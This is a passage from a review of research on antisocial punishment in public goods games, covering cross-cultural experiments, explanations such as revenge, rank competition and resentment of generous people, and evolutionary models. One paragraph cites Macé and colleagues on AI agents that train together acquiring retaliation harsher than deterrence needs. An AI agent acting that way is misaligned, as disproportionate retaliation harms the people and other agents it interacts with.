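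Suleiman and Samid ran the same game with 192 students in Haifa, Israel, and the results fell between those of Boston and Muscat. In fixed groups, average contributions rose only from 10.6 tokens in the first two rounds to 12.4 in the last two. Of the players they could classify in these groups, 37 percent punished someone who had contributed as much as they had or more. When the groups changed every round so that no two players met twice, 42 percent did so, which makes revenge a less obvious explanation.

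### Evidence from other societies

Later experiments confirm that punishment fails to raise cooperation in some societies. Their results are less consistent on whether people there are unusually inclined to punish cooperators.

Russia is the clearest case in which both are true, and the evidence there is not limited to students. In *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011), Gächter and Herrmann studied 566 younger and older people from urban and rural areas. Participants in all four groups punished contributors, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation. Gächter and Herrmann also compared Russian with Swiss participants in *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (2009). Antisocial punishment occurred among the Russians but was negligible among the Swiss, according to the summary by Weber, Schulz and colleagues in *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary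 cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (2023). Both studies used games that people played only once, so the Russians could not have been retaliating for earlier punishment.

Weber and colleagues expected a similar contrast between Morocco and Turkey on one side and the United States and Britain on the other. Their 360 students played a game once without punishment and then once with it. Each token spent on punishment removed two from the target. Students in all four countries punished free riders to a similar extent. Antisocial punishment was slightly lower in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

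Punishment nevertheless failed in the same places as before. Average contributions with and without it, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Britain | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Morocco | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Turkey | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Only the American and British increases were statistically significant.

Expectations seem to explain more of this than a taste for punishing cooperators does. Most students in every country were willing to contribute more if others did, but the Americans and British expected the other players to contribute more. In a simulation based on the game without punishment, differences in these expectations accounted for 37 percent of the gap in contributions between the two pairs of countries, and differences in willingness to match others accounted for 14 percent. The American and British students also expected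 more punishment for free riding. They overestimated how much the others would punish, but the threat of punishment can deter free riding even when people overestimate it.

Both this study and the 2008 one included students in Istanbul and Nottingham. In 2008, students in Istanbul used much more antisocial punishment than those in Nottingham, but Weber and colleagues found no such gap between Turkey and Britain. The most obvious difference between the studies is that the 2008 groups played together for ten rounds, during which grievances and mutual distrust could build up. Punishment was also more powerful in 2008, when each token spent removed three tokens instead of two, and this may also have contributed. If repetition is responsible, much of the variation across the 16 cities reflects how groups develop rather than a fixed national disposition. The Russian results show that group development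 cannot fully explain the differences everywhere.

The structure of the game can matter as much as the country. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* replicated the harmful effect of antisocial punishment in the standard game in Southern Europe. But when the smallest contribution determined everyone's return, participants from the same culture punished significantly less, and the option to punish substantially raised contributions.

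Results from India conflict. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) compared 962 potential punishers in the United States with 176 in India, all recruited online. In a two-person game, one player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 cents from the first player. When the theft left the victim poorer than the thief, 27 percent of the Americans and 50 percent of the Indians punished. Americans almost never punished a partner who had not stolen. Indians did so far more often, and they punished thieves more than honest partners only when the theft left the victim poorer than the thief. In data from an earlier version of the game, 16 percent of Indians and 3 percent of Americans punished a partner who had taken nothing.

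India's civic norms score, 6.84, was lower than that of any country in the 2008 study, so the result fits the earlier pattern. But two countries can differ in many other ways. Indian participants also punished more in general, and Bone and colleagues acknowledge that the antisocial punishment might be a by-product of this. Kamei, Sharma and Walker found less third-party punishment in India than in Britain. Indians may therefore punish readily when their own money is at stake but hesitate to intervene in other people's disputes, though the two studies differ too much in other respects to be sure.

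Wider comparisons give some support to the link with trust. Balliet and Van Lange combined experiments from 18 societies and, as Raihani and Bshary report, found that the option to punish increased cooperation more in wealthier and more trusting societies. They also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if punishment worked, so the average benefit of punishment is probably smaller than published studies suggest.

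The benefits of punishment seem fairly dependable within Europe. *Examining how cooperation benefits from peer-punishment* (2023) describes how Sergio Lo Iacono and colleagues replicated an experiment on groups that allow punishment. These groups did better at every site, although their advantage was smaller at two sites than in the original study.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues covered a wider range of societies than these experiments did, though still not the full range, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006). They compared 15 populations, many of them small-scale, using games in which one person divides a sum of money and someone else can pay to punish an unfair division. Some people in every population were willing to pay, but how many did so varied greatly. Populations that punished more also tended to share more, although this comparison cannot show whether one depends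 on the other. In some bargaining experiments, people also turned down unusually generous offers. Herrmann and colleagues compare these refusals to the punishment of high contributors.

The newest datasets are much larger, but they measure slightly different things. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) measured cooperation among more than 50,000 people in nationally representative samples from 125 countries and found more of it in richer countries. This makes it less likely that earlier studies found differences in cooperation only because they compared students, but it does not show whom people would punish.

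Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, compared how societies enforce cooperation, using ethnographic records of 128 preindustrial societies and surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries. The traditional code of the Pashtuns relies on revenge, while Chinese clans historically excluded offenders from future dealings. Otto finds that people rely more on revenge where they believe a victim loses honour by failing to respond and where they give more weight to the future, and less where they depend heavily on continuing exchanges of favours. A game in which the only sanction is an anonymous fine leaves out exclusion, damage to reputation and the loss of a valued partner. Students from a society that depends on those sanctions may therefore cooperate less in the laboratory than they do at home.

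## Why do people take revenge and punish cooperators?

A free rider who punishes a contributor pays for the punishment and may lose more money if the contributor responds by giving less in the next round. Researchers have explained this behaviour as revenge, rivalry over rank or partners, resentment, conformity, or a reaction to unpredictable fines. These explanations lead to different predictions about whom people punish and when, so experiments can partly distinguish them.

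### Revenge on a guess

Free riders in the 16 cities who wanted revenge had to guess who had punished them, and may have punished high contributors on suspicion. Herrmann and colleagues suggested such revenge as one source of antisocial punishment, because players who were punished more in one round tended to use more antisocial punishment in the next.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* separately analyzed eight cities with low to moderate contributions and a lot of antisocial punishment. The relationship was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. Samples of this size could easily miss a real effect, but the result is little evidence that revenge explains the high rates in Muscat or Athens.

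*The cost of noise* studied 320 people from 41 countries, who were regrouped after every round. Players who had just received more punishment spent more on antisocial punishment, but their spending on prosocial punishment rose by almost the same amount. Because the groups kept changing, their targets were usually not the people who had punished them. They seem to have been taking out their anger on whoever was in their current group, more than guessing who was responsible.

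Revenge also cannot explain the earliest cases. A few students in the 16 cities punished cooperators in the first round, before they had received any punishment themselves, as Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus*, a review of research on antisocial punishment.

### When players can hit back at the right person

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's design. Players who had received punishment learned who had assigned it and could pay to punish that person in return. Each player's identifying number changed between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a feud for long. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

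| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, no counter-punishment | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Fixed groups, counter-punishment | 3.5 | 8.4 | about 3 |
| Changing groups, no counter-punishment | 6.9 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Changing groups, counter-punishment | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The 5.0 is the average of the three sessions' figures. The paper gives 3.8, which does not match them. The sessions without counter-punishment had only 12 students each, and those students contributed more even when nobody could punish, so the comparison is rough. The difference over time is clearer. With counter-punishment, contributions in fixed groups started at around 12 tokens and fell steadily.

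Players retaliated against only 25 percent of punishments in changing groups and 30 percent in fixed ones, but the threat of retaliation seems to have been enough to discourage punishment. They punished less often than Fehr and Gächter's students had, even though there was more free riding to punish. Punishment was also much less effective, with only about 30 percent of punished players contributing more in the next round, compared with 78 to 89 percent in Zurich.

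In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens for most of the experiment, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three hardly punished the fourth, and from the seventh round they contributed much less. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points without getting the others to contribute more. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), reports that groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish.

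An experiment by Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, which Sylwester and colleagues describe, supports the view that revenge caused the decline. Adding a second punishment stage reduced contributions when players could identify who had punished them. It did not reduce contributions when players could see how much punishment others had received but not who had punished them.

However, when Andrighetto and colleagues let players keep the same identity throughout a similar game, they found no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Whether players could communicate mattered much more.

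If antisocial punishment were mostly misdirected revenge, people who can retaliate against the right person should stop punishing cooperators in the ordinary punishment stage. Sylwester and colleagues report that antisocial punishment in that stage was about as common in Nikiforakis's published experiment as in the standard game, but *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes a substantial drop, which players made up for in the counter-punishment stage. Nikiforakis's work is therefore better evidence of how fear of revenge affects cooperation than of why people punish cooperators.

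### Rank

Sylwester and colleagues favour a different explanation, that antisocial punishment is aggression in a competition for status. Each token spent takes three from the target, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to that person. They argue that where resources are scarce and rank determines who gets them, habitually paying to lower others' rank could benefit the individual in the long run.

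If people punish cooperators to improve their own position relative to them, they should stop when punishing costs them at least as much as it costs the target. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found this in Switzerland. When spending one token removed only one from the target, antisocial punishment disappeared, while cooperators went on punishing free riders. But in a similar experiment with Dutch speakers, Egas and Riedl found that antisocial punishment became less common without disappearing. It made up 28 percent of all punishment when one token removed three, the usual rate, about 20 percent when both sides lost the same amount, and 13 percent when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. Someone who spends three tokens to remove one loses two tokens relative to the target, so a wish for higher rank cannot explain antisocial punishment at that rate.

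Masclet and colleagues gave players a way to express disapproval that cost nobody any money. Players used it against low contributors but not against high ones. This fits the idea that antisocial punishers want to reduce other people's earnings rather than influence their contributions, but it does not show why they want to do so.

The rank explanation has another problem in the public goods game, because a free rider already earns more than the contributors. A free rider who spends five tokens on punishing one of three full contributors reduces their own lead over the other two from 20 tokens to 15. Sylwester and colleagues acknowledge that punishers can lose earnings relative to bystanders in this way. A free rider who wanted to come first would do better to punish another free rider.

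Competition between groups does seem to matter. Goette and colleagues found that members of Swiss army platoons did not punish cooperators more just for belonging to a different platoon. But when the platoons competed, people directed most of their punishment at members of the other platoon, both cooperators and free riders.

### Looking bad by comparison

People also compete to look generous, because most of us prefer generous partners. Someone who contributes little can become a more attractive partner by contributing more or by stopping others from contributing so much. In *Why Hate the Good Guy*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested whether people use antisocial punishment to keep others from contributing so much. Participants played a public goods game with punishment, and some were also competing to be chosen for a later trust game, in which one player hands money to another and relies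 on that person to return a share.

Participants punished cooperators more when they were competing to be chosen as partners. Differences in contributions, prosocial punishment or confusion about the rules could not explain the increase, and APS's *You're Making Us Look Bad!*, a summary of the study, reports that the researchers also checked for retaliation. This is unusually direct evidence of a motive, because the experimenters changed the incentive to look good and antisocial punishment changed with it. It explains less about the 16 cities, where nobody was choosing partners and students would have had to bring a worry about looking bad from ordinary life.

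Psychologists call criticism of people who behave unusually well "do-gooder derogation". The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* compares it to colleagues telling a hard worker to slow down because the rest look lazy. It can occur without a punishment stage. Parks and Stone found that Americans voted to expel the most selfish members of a group, but also those who gave a great deal and took little. Expelling a generous member leaves everyone else with less money, so a wish for higher earnings does not explain the vote. The researchers suggested that people disliked being compared with generous members and did not want to live up to their standard.

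If this is the motive, the most generous person should attract more hostility than other generous people. Groups of four are too small to test this well, so Kuběna and colleagues put 118 people in Prague, mostly students, into groups of twelve. They named the effect they were looking for after the heroine of the Marquis de Sade's novel *Justine*, a virtuous woman who is repeatedly abused.

Punishment fell as contributions rose, but only up to a point. Players whose contributions ranked ninth or tenth from the bottom were punished least. The highest contributors received 0.31 punishment points on average, compared with 0.16 for other players in the upper half. When the highest contribution was far above the rest, the figures were 0.47 and 0.19. These amounts are small compared with the average of 1.64 for all players, and being very generous was still much safer than free riding.

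Twenty-five players punished cooperators in a way the researchers classed as malicious, and 15 of them punished the top contributor at least once. They contributed less than other players. They also punished free riders, so they were not defending free riders as a group.

This result is harder to explain as competition for money, because punishing the top contributors cost about one and a half times as much per unit of damage as punishing the lowest. The difference arose because fines were a percentage of the target's earnings, as in Fehr and Gächter's earlier design. Kuběna and colleagues think the most likely motive is envy of the people least like oneself, but they cannot rule out misdirected revenge, because a low contributor may suspect the most generous player of imposing the fines.

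### Conformity and unpredictable fines

Perhaps people punish whatever is unusual. Cooperators would then be punished most where few people cooperate, which would fit the pattern across the 16 cities. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tested this in two online experiments with 1,039 participants. A computer played the partners in a series of one-off prisoner's dilemmas. 60 percent of the partners cooperated for some participants, and 40 percent for the others. The experimenters told everyone in advance what most partners would do.

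Antisocial punishment rose when cooperation was common, which is the opposite of what conformity predicts. It also rose in the second experiment, where partners could not punish, so participants were not avenging a fine. The researchers suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, and that some defectors punish the cooperator because of that embarrassment. If they are right, the result supports resentment as an explanation.

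Conformity may still affect the punishment of free riders. Participants punished defectors more when defection was rare, as one would expect if they were partly reacting to unusual behaviour. A 60 percent majority also sets a fairly weak norm, and a larger majority might have produced more pressure to conform.

*The cost of noise* tested another influence, unpredictability. In the control group, each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In the noisiest group it took anything from zero to six, though the average was still three. Antisocial punishment roughly doubled in the noisiest group, and players earned 5.6 units a round instead of 10.1. The researchers suggest that a fine that is heavier than expected seems unfair and makes people angry, though they did not design the experiment to test this. If so, unpredictability provokes revenge rather than being a separate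 motive.

Mistakes are unlikely to account for much antisocial punishment. In a study reviewed by Sylwester and colleagues, Ones and Putterman identified antisocial punishers in five preliminary rounds and grouped them together without telling them. These players kept punishing cooperators up to the final rounds, when anyone who had misunderstood the game should have realized their mistake.

### Why people want revenge

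Revenge has a downside for the avenger and does not undo the original harm. The usual evolutionary explanation is deterrence, which McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak defended in 2013. On this account, a capacity for revenge spread because others were less likely to harm people who had it.

Wanting revenge might work better than calculating when it is worthwhile. Suppose a thief can take 10 units from someone, who can then spend 6 to make the thief lose 15. If the two will never meet again, a calculating victim does nothing, and a thief who knows this will steal. A thief who knows that the victim wants revenge for its own sake expects to lose 5 units overall and leaves that person alone. Over 100 such encounters, the calculating person loses 1,000 units, while a vengeful person whom five thieves misjudge loses 5 × (10 + 6) = 80. The desire for revenge leaves that person much better off overall,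 even though each act of revenge is a loss. Macé and colleagues call such a preference a commitment device.

The same example shows how the motive can go further than deterrence requires. A person who spends 12 units on each act of revenge loses 110 units, while the more moderate avenger loses 80. Both avoid a loss of 1,000, so selection strongly favours both over the calculating person but only weakly favours the moderate avenger over the harsher one. Macé and colleagues raise a similar possibility for AI agents that train together. If no agent defects because defecting would bring endless retaliation, training never penalises the retaliation for being too harsh. They add that a simple desire to hurt offenders may be easier to acquire than the ability to work out when hurting them is useful.

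The motive can also operate where deterrence is impossible. Someone who is insulted may feel just as angry when nobody will ever learn how they responded. According to Macé and colleagues, a 2019 review of revenge research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand found that people do not seem to think consciously about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

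Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, recorded people discussing the decision. Some of their 336 students in York played in teams of three that had a minute to chat online before each choice. Two readers classified the teams' reasons. Of the reasons they could classify reliably, only emotional ones predicted counter-punishment. On average, people lost 1.9 points to counter-punishment if they had punished low contributors and 2.6 if they had punished other players, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players apparently retaliated with little regard for whether they had deserved the punishment.

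Other experiments suggest that people who take revenge do care about intention and blame. In a brain-imaging study by de Quervain and colleagues, which Sylwester and colleagues describe, punishing an unfair partner activated brain areas associated with reward. When chance had decided the unequal division, only three of 14 participants punished. Hopfensitz and Reuben found that people mainly retaliated when they felt angry and did not feel guilty. Free riders who accept that they were in the wrong may therefore choose not to retaliate.

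Revenge can deter people even when the avenger doesn't intend it to. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014), many people paid to retaliate against an observer who had punished them, although they played only once and had nothing to gain. Observers who faced this threat were much less willing to punish selfish behaviour. The avengers' motive was separate from the effect of their revenge, as the deterrence account requires. But this cannot show that the motive evolved because it deters people. Macé and colleagues leave open whether something else also favoured it.

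### Which explanations survive

Conformity is the weakest of these explanations, at least for the punishment of cooperators. Competition to be chosen has the best direct support, and resentment of generous people fits both the Prague results and the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Revenge explains counter-punishment and probably some of the antisocial punishment in later rounds. A wish for higher relative earnings may explain why some people stop punishing cooperators when punishment becomes more expensive, but not why others keep paying more than their victims lose.

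Revenge and competition for partners have different implications for coselection. Vengefulness protects whoever has it, and does not need cooperation to be useful. It can stop people from cheating a cooperator, but in Nikiforakis's experiment it mainly protected free riders from punishment. Competition for partners is more closely tied to cooperation. When people choose partners for their generosity, they give everyone a reason to be generous, but also give less generous people a reason to attack those who outdo them.

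## Does cooperation still evolve when cooperators can be punished?

Some people punish cooperators, but in most early models of how punishment evolved, agents can punish only free riders. This gives cooperators a defence that no other strategy has, and much of the models' success depends on it. If any agent can punish any other, punishment can protect free riding as readily as cooperation. Cooperation can still evolve, but only under further conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

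### The option to stay out

In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues tried to explain how punishers could spread when rare. In their model, five members of a population of 100 repeatedly choose between a safe income of 1 and joining a public goods game. Contributing costs 1, and the players equally share three times the total contributions. If only one person wants to play, there is no game and that person receives the safe income.

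The model has four strategies. Cooperators contribute and never punish. Defectors play but contribute nothing. Nonparticipants take the safe income. Punishers contribute and pay 0.3 to take 1 from each defector in their group. Individuals tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random.

Without punishers, the population cycles from cooperating to defecting to leaving the game, and back to cooperating. If everybody cooperates, each player earns 2. A defector who joins four cooperators earns 2.4 while they earn 1.4, so defectors spread. Once everybody defects, players earn nothing and nonparticipants earn 1, so people leave the game. The few who still play are then in small groups, where players do better by contributing. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, compared with 0.6 in a group of five. Two cooperators earn 2 each, more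 than nonparticipants, so cooperation spreads, groups grow and players again do better by defecting. Over the long run, the population spends 39 percent of its time cooperating, 13 percent defecting and 48 percent out of the game.

Punishers can enter this cycle at the same point as cooperators, when groups are small and there are few defectors to punish. Once punishers are common, a defector who meets four of them loses 4 and ends with a payoff of −1.6. When nobody defects, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so cooperators can replace punishers only by luck. A single cooperator has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over a population of punishers, while a single nonparticipant has about a 1 in 4 chance of taking over a population of defectors. The population therefore consists of punishers 72 percent of the time and cooperators 14 percent of the time.

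When everyone has to play, defectors take over almost completely. In Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, Karl Sigmund, one of the researchers, compared the model to a game between cops and robbers. The robbers win if the game is compulsory, but if people can stay out, "then everyone becomes a cop".

Punishing more people does not help the punishers. When Hauert and colleagues had punishers fine nonparticipants as heavily as defectors, the punishers' share fell from 72 to 40 percent, because punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff and rare punishers then had many more people to punish.

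### Letting everyone punish

In *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) kept the optional game but let every type of agent punish every other type. A strategy specifies whether an agent cooperates, defects or stays out, and whether it punishes cooperators, defectors and nonparticipants. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies; the earlier model included four of them.

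At each step, one randomly chosen agent changes strategy. It usually copies another agent, and the probability of copying agent j is proportional to e^πⱼ, where πⱼ is j's payoff. With a small probability u, it picks a strategy at random instead. If u is tiny, a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The chance that a single agent with strategy A takes over a population of N agents with strategy B is

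ρ = 1 / (1 + S₁ + S₂ + … + S_(N−1)), where Sₖ = e^([π_B(1) − π_A(1)] + … + [π_B(k) − π_A(k)])

Here π_A(i) and π_B(i) are the payoffs of the two strategies when i agents use A. If the payoffs are always equal, every S is 1 and the chance is 1/N. Rand and Nowak used these probabilities to calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy.

They began with the values in the 2007 model and then averaged over 100,000 random combinations. The population stayed at 100, groups at five and the cost of contributing at 1. The multiplier r ranged from 1 to 5, the safe income from 0 to r − 1, the cost of punishing from 0 to 5, and the fine from one to five times that cost. The average results were:

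| | No punishment | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | Anyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 33.7% | 86.8% | 33.6% |
| Defect | 18.4% | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| Stay out | 47.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Punish cooperators | – | – | 39.6% |
| Punish defectors | – | 77.6% | 41.3% |
| Punish nonparticipants | – | – | 37.2% |

With all 24 strategies available, punishment did not raise average cooperation. Cooperation stayed below half in more than 98 percent of the combinations.

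The three most common strategies, with shares of 20 to 22 percent each, are cooperators who punish only defectors, defectors who punish only nonparticipants, and nonparticipants who punish only cooperators. All three punish the type that would otherwise replace them, so punishment can hold the population at any of the three. With the 2007 values, a cooperator who enters a population of nonparticipants that punish cooperators meets four of them, and their punishment lowers the cooperator's payoff by 4. Cooperators can therefore no longer restart the cycle.

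About four fifths of the agents that punish cooperators are nonparticipants, and nearly all the rest are defectors. Cooperators who punish other cooperators almost disappear. Selection in this model therefore favors agents that punish the main rival of their own strategy, and cooperation has no special link with punishment. Across the random combinations, cooperation was lowest where punishment of cooperators was most common, much as in the 16 cities.

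Strong punishment did not help either. Where cooperation exceeded 65 percent, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall, and the multiplier was large. When fines are weak, the outcome depends on the returns from cooperating, but heavy fines let players defend any strategy.

In a version of the model where participation was compulsory, the population consisted almost entirely of defectors, and half of them punished cooperators. This does not match the behavior of real players in compulsory games, many of whom contribute. Rand and Nowak suggest that people bring habits to the laboratory that evolved in settings where they could choose not to take part.

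The first experiment tested this idea with 73 people recruited online, who could play a public goods game with 40 cents or take a fixed 50 cents. Everyone then played a compulsory version with new partners. The 32 percent who had opted out contributed an average of 20.4 cents in the compulsory game, compared with 29.4 cents for the others.

A second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. Participants chose no punishment (0), mild punishment (1) or severe punishment (2) for each level of contribution. Those who had opted out of the first game chose an average punishment of 0.59 for people who contributed at least as much as they did, while the other participants chose 0.30. Those who had opted out also punished full contributors more, even after Rand and Nowak allowed for the punishers' own contributions.

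The results only partly fit the prediction that nonparticipants are the main punishers of cooperators. The model's most common nonparticipants punish only cooperators, whereas the people who opted out punished low contributors about as much as everyone else did. Distrust could also explain the pattern, because someone who expects little from others may stay out, contribute little and punish widely. Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary and accept that it could have other explanations.

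### Frequent mutation and local interaction

These calculations assume that new strategies are rare. In 2009, Traulsen and colleagues argued that frequent random experimentation helps cooperation by maintaining the supply of punishers, but in their model only cooperators could punish. Hauser, Nowak and Rand removed that restriction in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (2014).

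They first considered the extreme case in which agents nearly always choose at random, so that every strategy is about equally common. Selection then favours cooperation if cooperators earn more than the average agent. In a compulsory game, the difference is:

| | Cooperators' earnings minus the average |
|---|---|
| No punishment | −Fc/2 |
| Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | −Fc/3 + [N(n − 1)/(N − 1)](2β − γ)/18 |
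| Anyone can punish anyone | −Fc/2 |

Here Fc is the net cost of contributing, after subtracting the contributor's own share of the return, n is the group size, β is the fine and γ is the cost of imposing it. With the values from the 2007 model, the results are roughly −0.21, +0.24 and −0.21. Punishment makes no difference in the last case because random choice produces equal numbers of agents that punish cooperators and agents that punish defectors, and their effects cancel.

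Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that mutation this frequent is unrealistic, so they also simulated a wide range of lower rates. With the full set of strategies, selection did not favour cooperation at any mutation rate, whether or not agents could stay out. At high rates, selection also worked against every kind of punishment.

Interacting mainly with neighbours often helps cooperators, because they benefit from one another's contributions. Hauser and colleagues summarise a 2010 model by Rand, Armao and others in which agents on a grid play prisoner's dilemmas. When defectors could punish cooperators, cooperative mutants could no longer invade a population of defectors, at least in the version where low earners were more likely to die. Hauser and colleagues also describe a 2012 model by Powers and colleagues, with a population divided into groups, in which punishment promoted cooperation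 much less once antisocial punishers were included.

### Can nonparticipants punish?

Nonparticipants do most of the punishing of cooperators in Rand and Nowak's model, so it matters whether someone outside the game could punish participants. In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) let participants punish one another in any way, but nonparticipants could neither punish nor be punished. With the nine strategies that remain, punishment again supports cooperation when mutation is rare.

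Of the three types in the cycle, only cooperators can use punishment against the type that normally replaces them, because defectors have to play in order to exploit them. Defectors can keep cooperators out by punishing them, but they cannot punish people for leaving the game, so nonparticipants still replace them. Nonparticipants cannot punish the cooperators who restart the game.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares the models with 4, 9 and 24 strategies. Under strong selection, the models with 4 and 9 strategies produced the same amount of cooperation, while the model with 24 produced far less. García and Traulsen argue that researchers should include every strategy of similar complexity, but should also specify what the game represents. In a group hunt, for example, someone who was elsewhere cannot tell who contributed and so has no basis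 for punishing anyone.

This objection is reasonable but does not apply everywhere. A farmer who refuses to join an irrigation scheme can still see who maintains the canal, and can damage it. The result also depends on mutation being rare. Hauser and colleagues found that when mutation was frequent, exempting nonparticipants made cooperation less successful than it was with no punishment at all, because participants kept punishing one another while nonparticipants lost nothing.

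### Reputation and visible institutions

In the models so far, agents decide whether to contribute without knowing whether anyone will punish them. If they know how their partners have punished in the past, they can adjust. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and a partner is known to take 3 from anyone who defects. The agent does better by cooperating with that partner, who then receives help and seldom has to punish. A reputation for punishing free riders is therefore profitable. Punishing cooperators is self-defeating once it becomes known, because it only gives other agents a reason to defect.

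Hilbe and Traulsen showed in a 2012 model that under these conditions cooperation and punishment can evolve together even if both are rare at first, with punishment aimed only at those who fail to cooperate. Punishers benefit personally, so nobody has to sacrifice anything for the group. But the mechanism works only if people can tell who punished whom, and the players in the 16 cities could not.

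Agents can also get the same information from a visible institution. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let agents pay into a pool that punishes defectors, a pool that punishes cooperators, both or neither. Agents then decide whether to contribute to the public good, and may base that decision on which pools exist. The four funding choices and 16 ways of responding to the pools make 64 strategies, plus the option to stay out.

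If agents cannot see the pools, nine strategies remain. In simulations of this case, allowing pools that punish cooperators lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points. These pools never became common, but they helped other uncooperative strategies spread.

When agents can see the pools, the population settles into a stable mixture of supporters, who fund the pool against defectors, and opportunists, who contribute only when that pool exists. The share of opportunists is

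x = (γ/(rc − c))^(1/(n − 1))

where γ is the cost of funding the pool. With the values that García and Traulsen used (γ = 0.7, r = 3, c = 1, n = 5), opportunists make up about 77 percent of the population. Supporters are only 23 percent, but about 73 percent of groups contain at least one, which is enough to establish the pool and make the whole group contribute. Both types earn 1.3 on average. An agent that funds a pool against cooperators could earn at most 0.8, because the existing pool would fine it for defecting.

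The opportunists are also second-order free riders, but they do not destroy the system, because an opportunist in a group without a supporter earns nothing. This mixture does not require the option to stay out, but people must know about the pool before they decide, and one supporter must be able to establish the pool.

### Defectors who do not punish

Antisocial punishment costs money too, so defectors can leave it to other defectors. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) studies the consequences on a square grid, where each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and sometimes copies a more successful neighbour. Some cooperators punish defectors, some defectors punish cooperators, and the other players never punish.

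With a multiplier of 3.8, cooperators can survive by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers hardly matter. With a multiplier of 3, clustering is not enough for them to survive. If every cooperator and every defector punishes, cooperation dies out whatever the fine and the cost of punishing.

Adding defectors who do not punish can reverse this. Szolnoki and Perc simulated a grid of 800 by 800 players, with a maximum fine of 0.8 and a maximum cost of 0.36. Cooperators nearly disappeared, but one small cluster of punishing cooperators survived among non-punishing defectors and eventually filled the grid. In a group with two cooperators, a punishing defector has a payoff 0.18 lower than a non-punishing defector in the same position. Non-punishing defectors therefore form a layer around the cluster that keeps punishing defectors away, and the punishing cooperators gradually displace the non-punishing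 defectors.

For this to work, punishing has to lower the punisher's payoff enough to put antisocial punishers at a disadvantage, but not so much that cooperators cannot sustain it. It also takes luck, because in a smaller population the last punishing cooperators could easily have died out before a cluster formed. Szolnoki and Perc regard that as a distortion caused by too small a grid, but many human groups are small.

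*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) found a similar role for defectors in a model with reputations. One player can give up c to give another a larger benefit b. "Integrated strong reciprocators" help their next partner if someone has just helped them. Otherwise they help players with good reputations and punish players with bad ones. Any player who departs from this rule gets a bad reputation.

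Someone who helps everybody loses their good reputation by helping a defector, and the reciprocators then punish them. If there were no defectors, these unconditional helpers would keep their good reputations and could replace the reciprocators by chance, which would leave the population easy to exploit. A stable minority, or even a majority, of defectors prevents this. Without punishment, the share of reciprocators is (b − 2c)/(b − c), where b is the benefit of help and c is its cost, or 50 percent when the benefit is three times the cost. Punishment raises that share. It also raises average earnings if help is valuable enough and punishment takes enough from its target relative to its cost to the punisher.

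The model makes the demanding assumptions that the population is infinite, everyone agrees on everyone else's reputation, and nobody makes mistakes. Reciprocators also cannot spread until they exceed a minimum share of the population. Sasaki and Uchida argue that defectors protect the system against antisocial punishers too, but their main analysis covers only reciprocators, defectors and unconditional helpers, so it gives that claim weaker support.

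### Returns from cooperation and the price of punishment

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) presents a model without optional participation, reputation or, in the basic version, local interaction. Cooperators can pay into a pool that punishes defectors, and defectors can pay into another that punishes cooperators. Each pool also spends part of its money punishing people on its own side who did not pay into it.

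When the punishment pools were powerful, antisocial punishers took over if the return on the public good was low. Punishing cooperators took over if it was high enough, even though each contributor still lost money on their own contribution. Neither kind of punisher evolved unless the pools spent enough on punishing both the other side and those on their own side who didn't pay into the pool. When individuals played with neighbours on a grid, punishing cooperators needed a lower return to win.

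The size of the contribution to the punishment pool also mattered. When it was very small, antisocial punishers won, and when it was very large, nobody punished. Punishing cooperators did best when it was about as large as the contribution to the public good. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, antisocial punishers also have their best chance when punishers give up little to punish.

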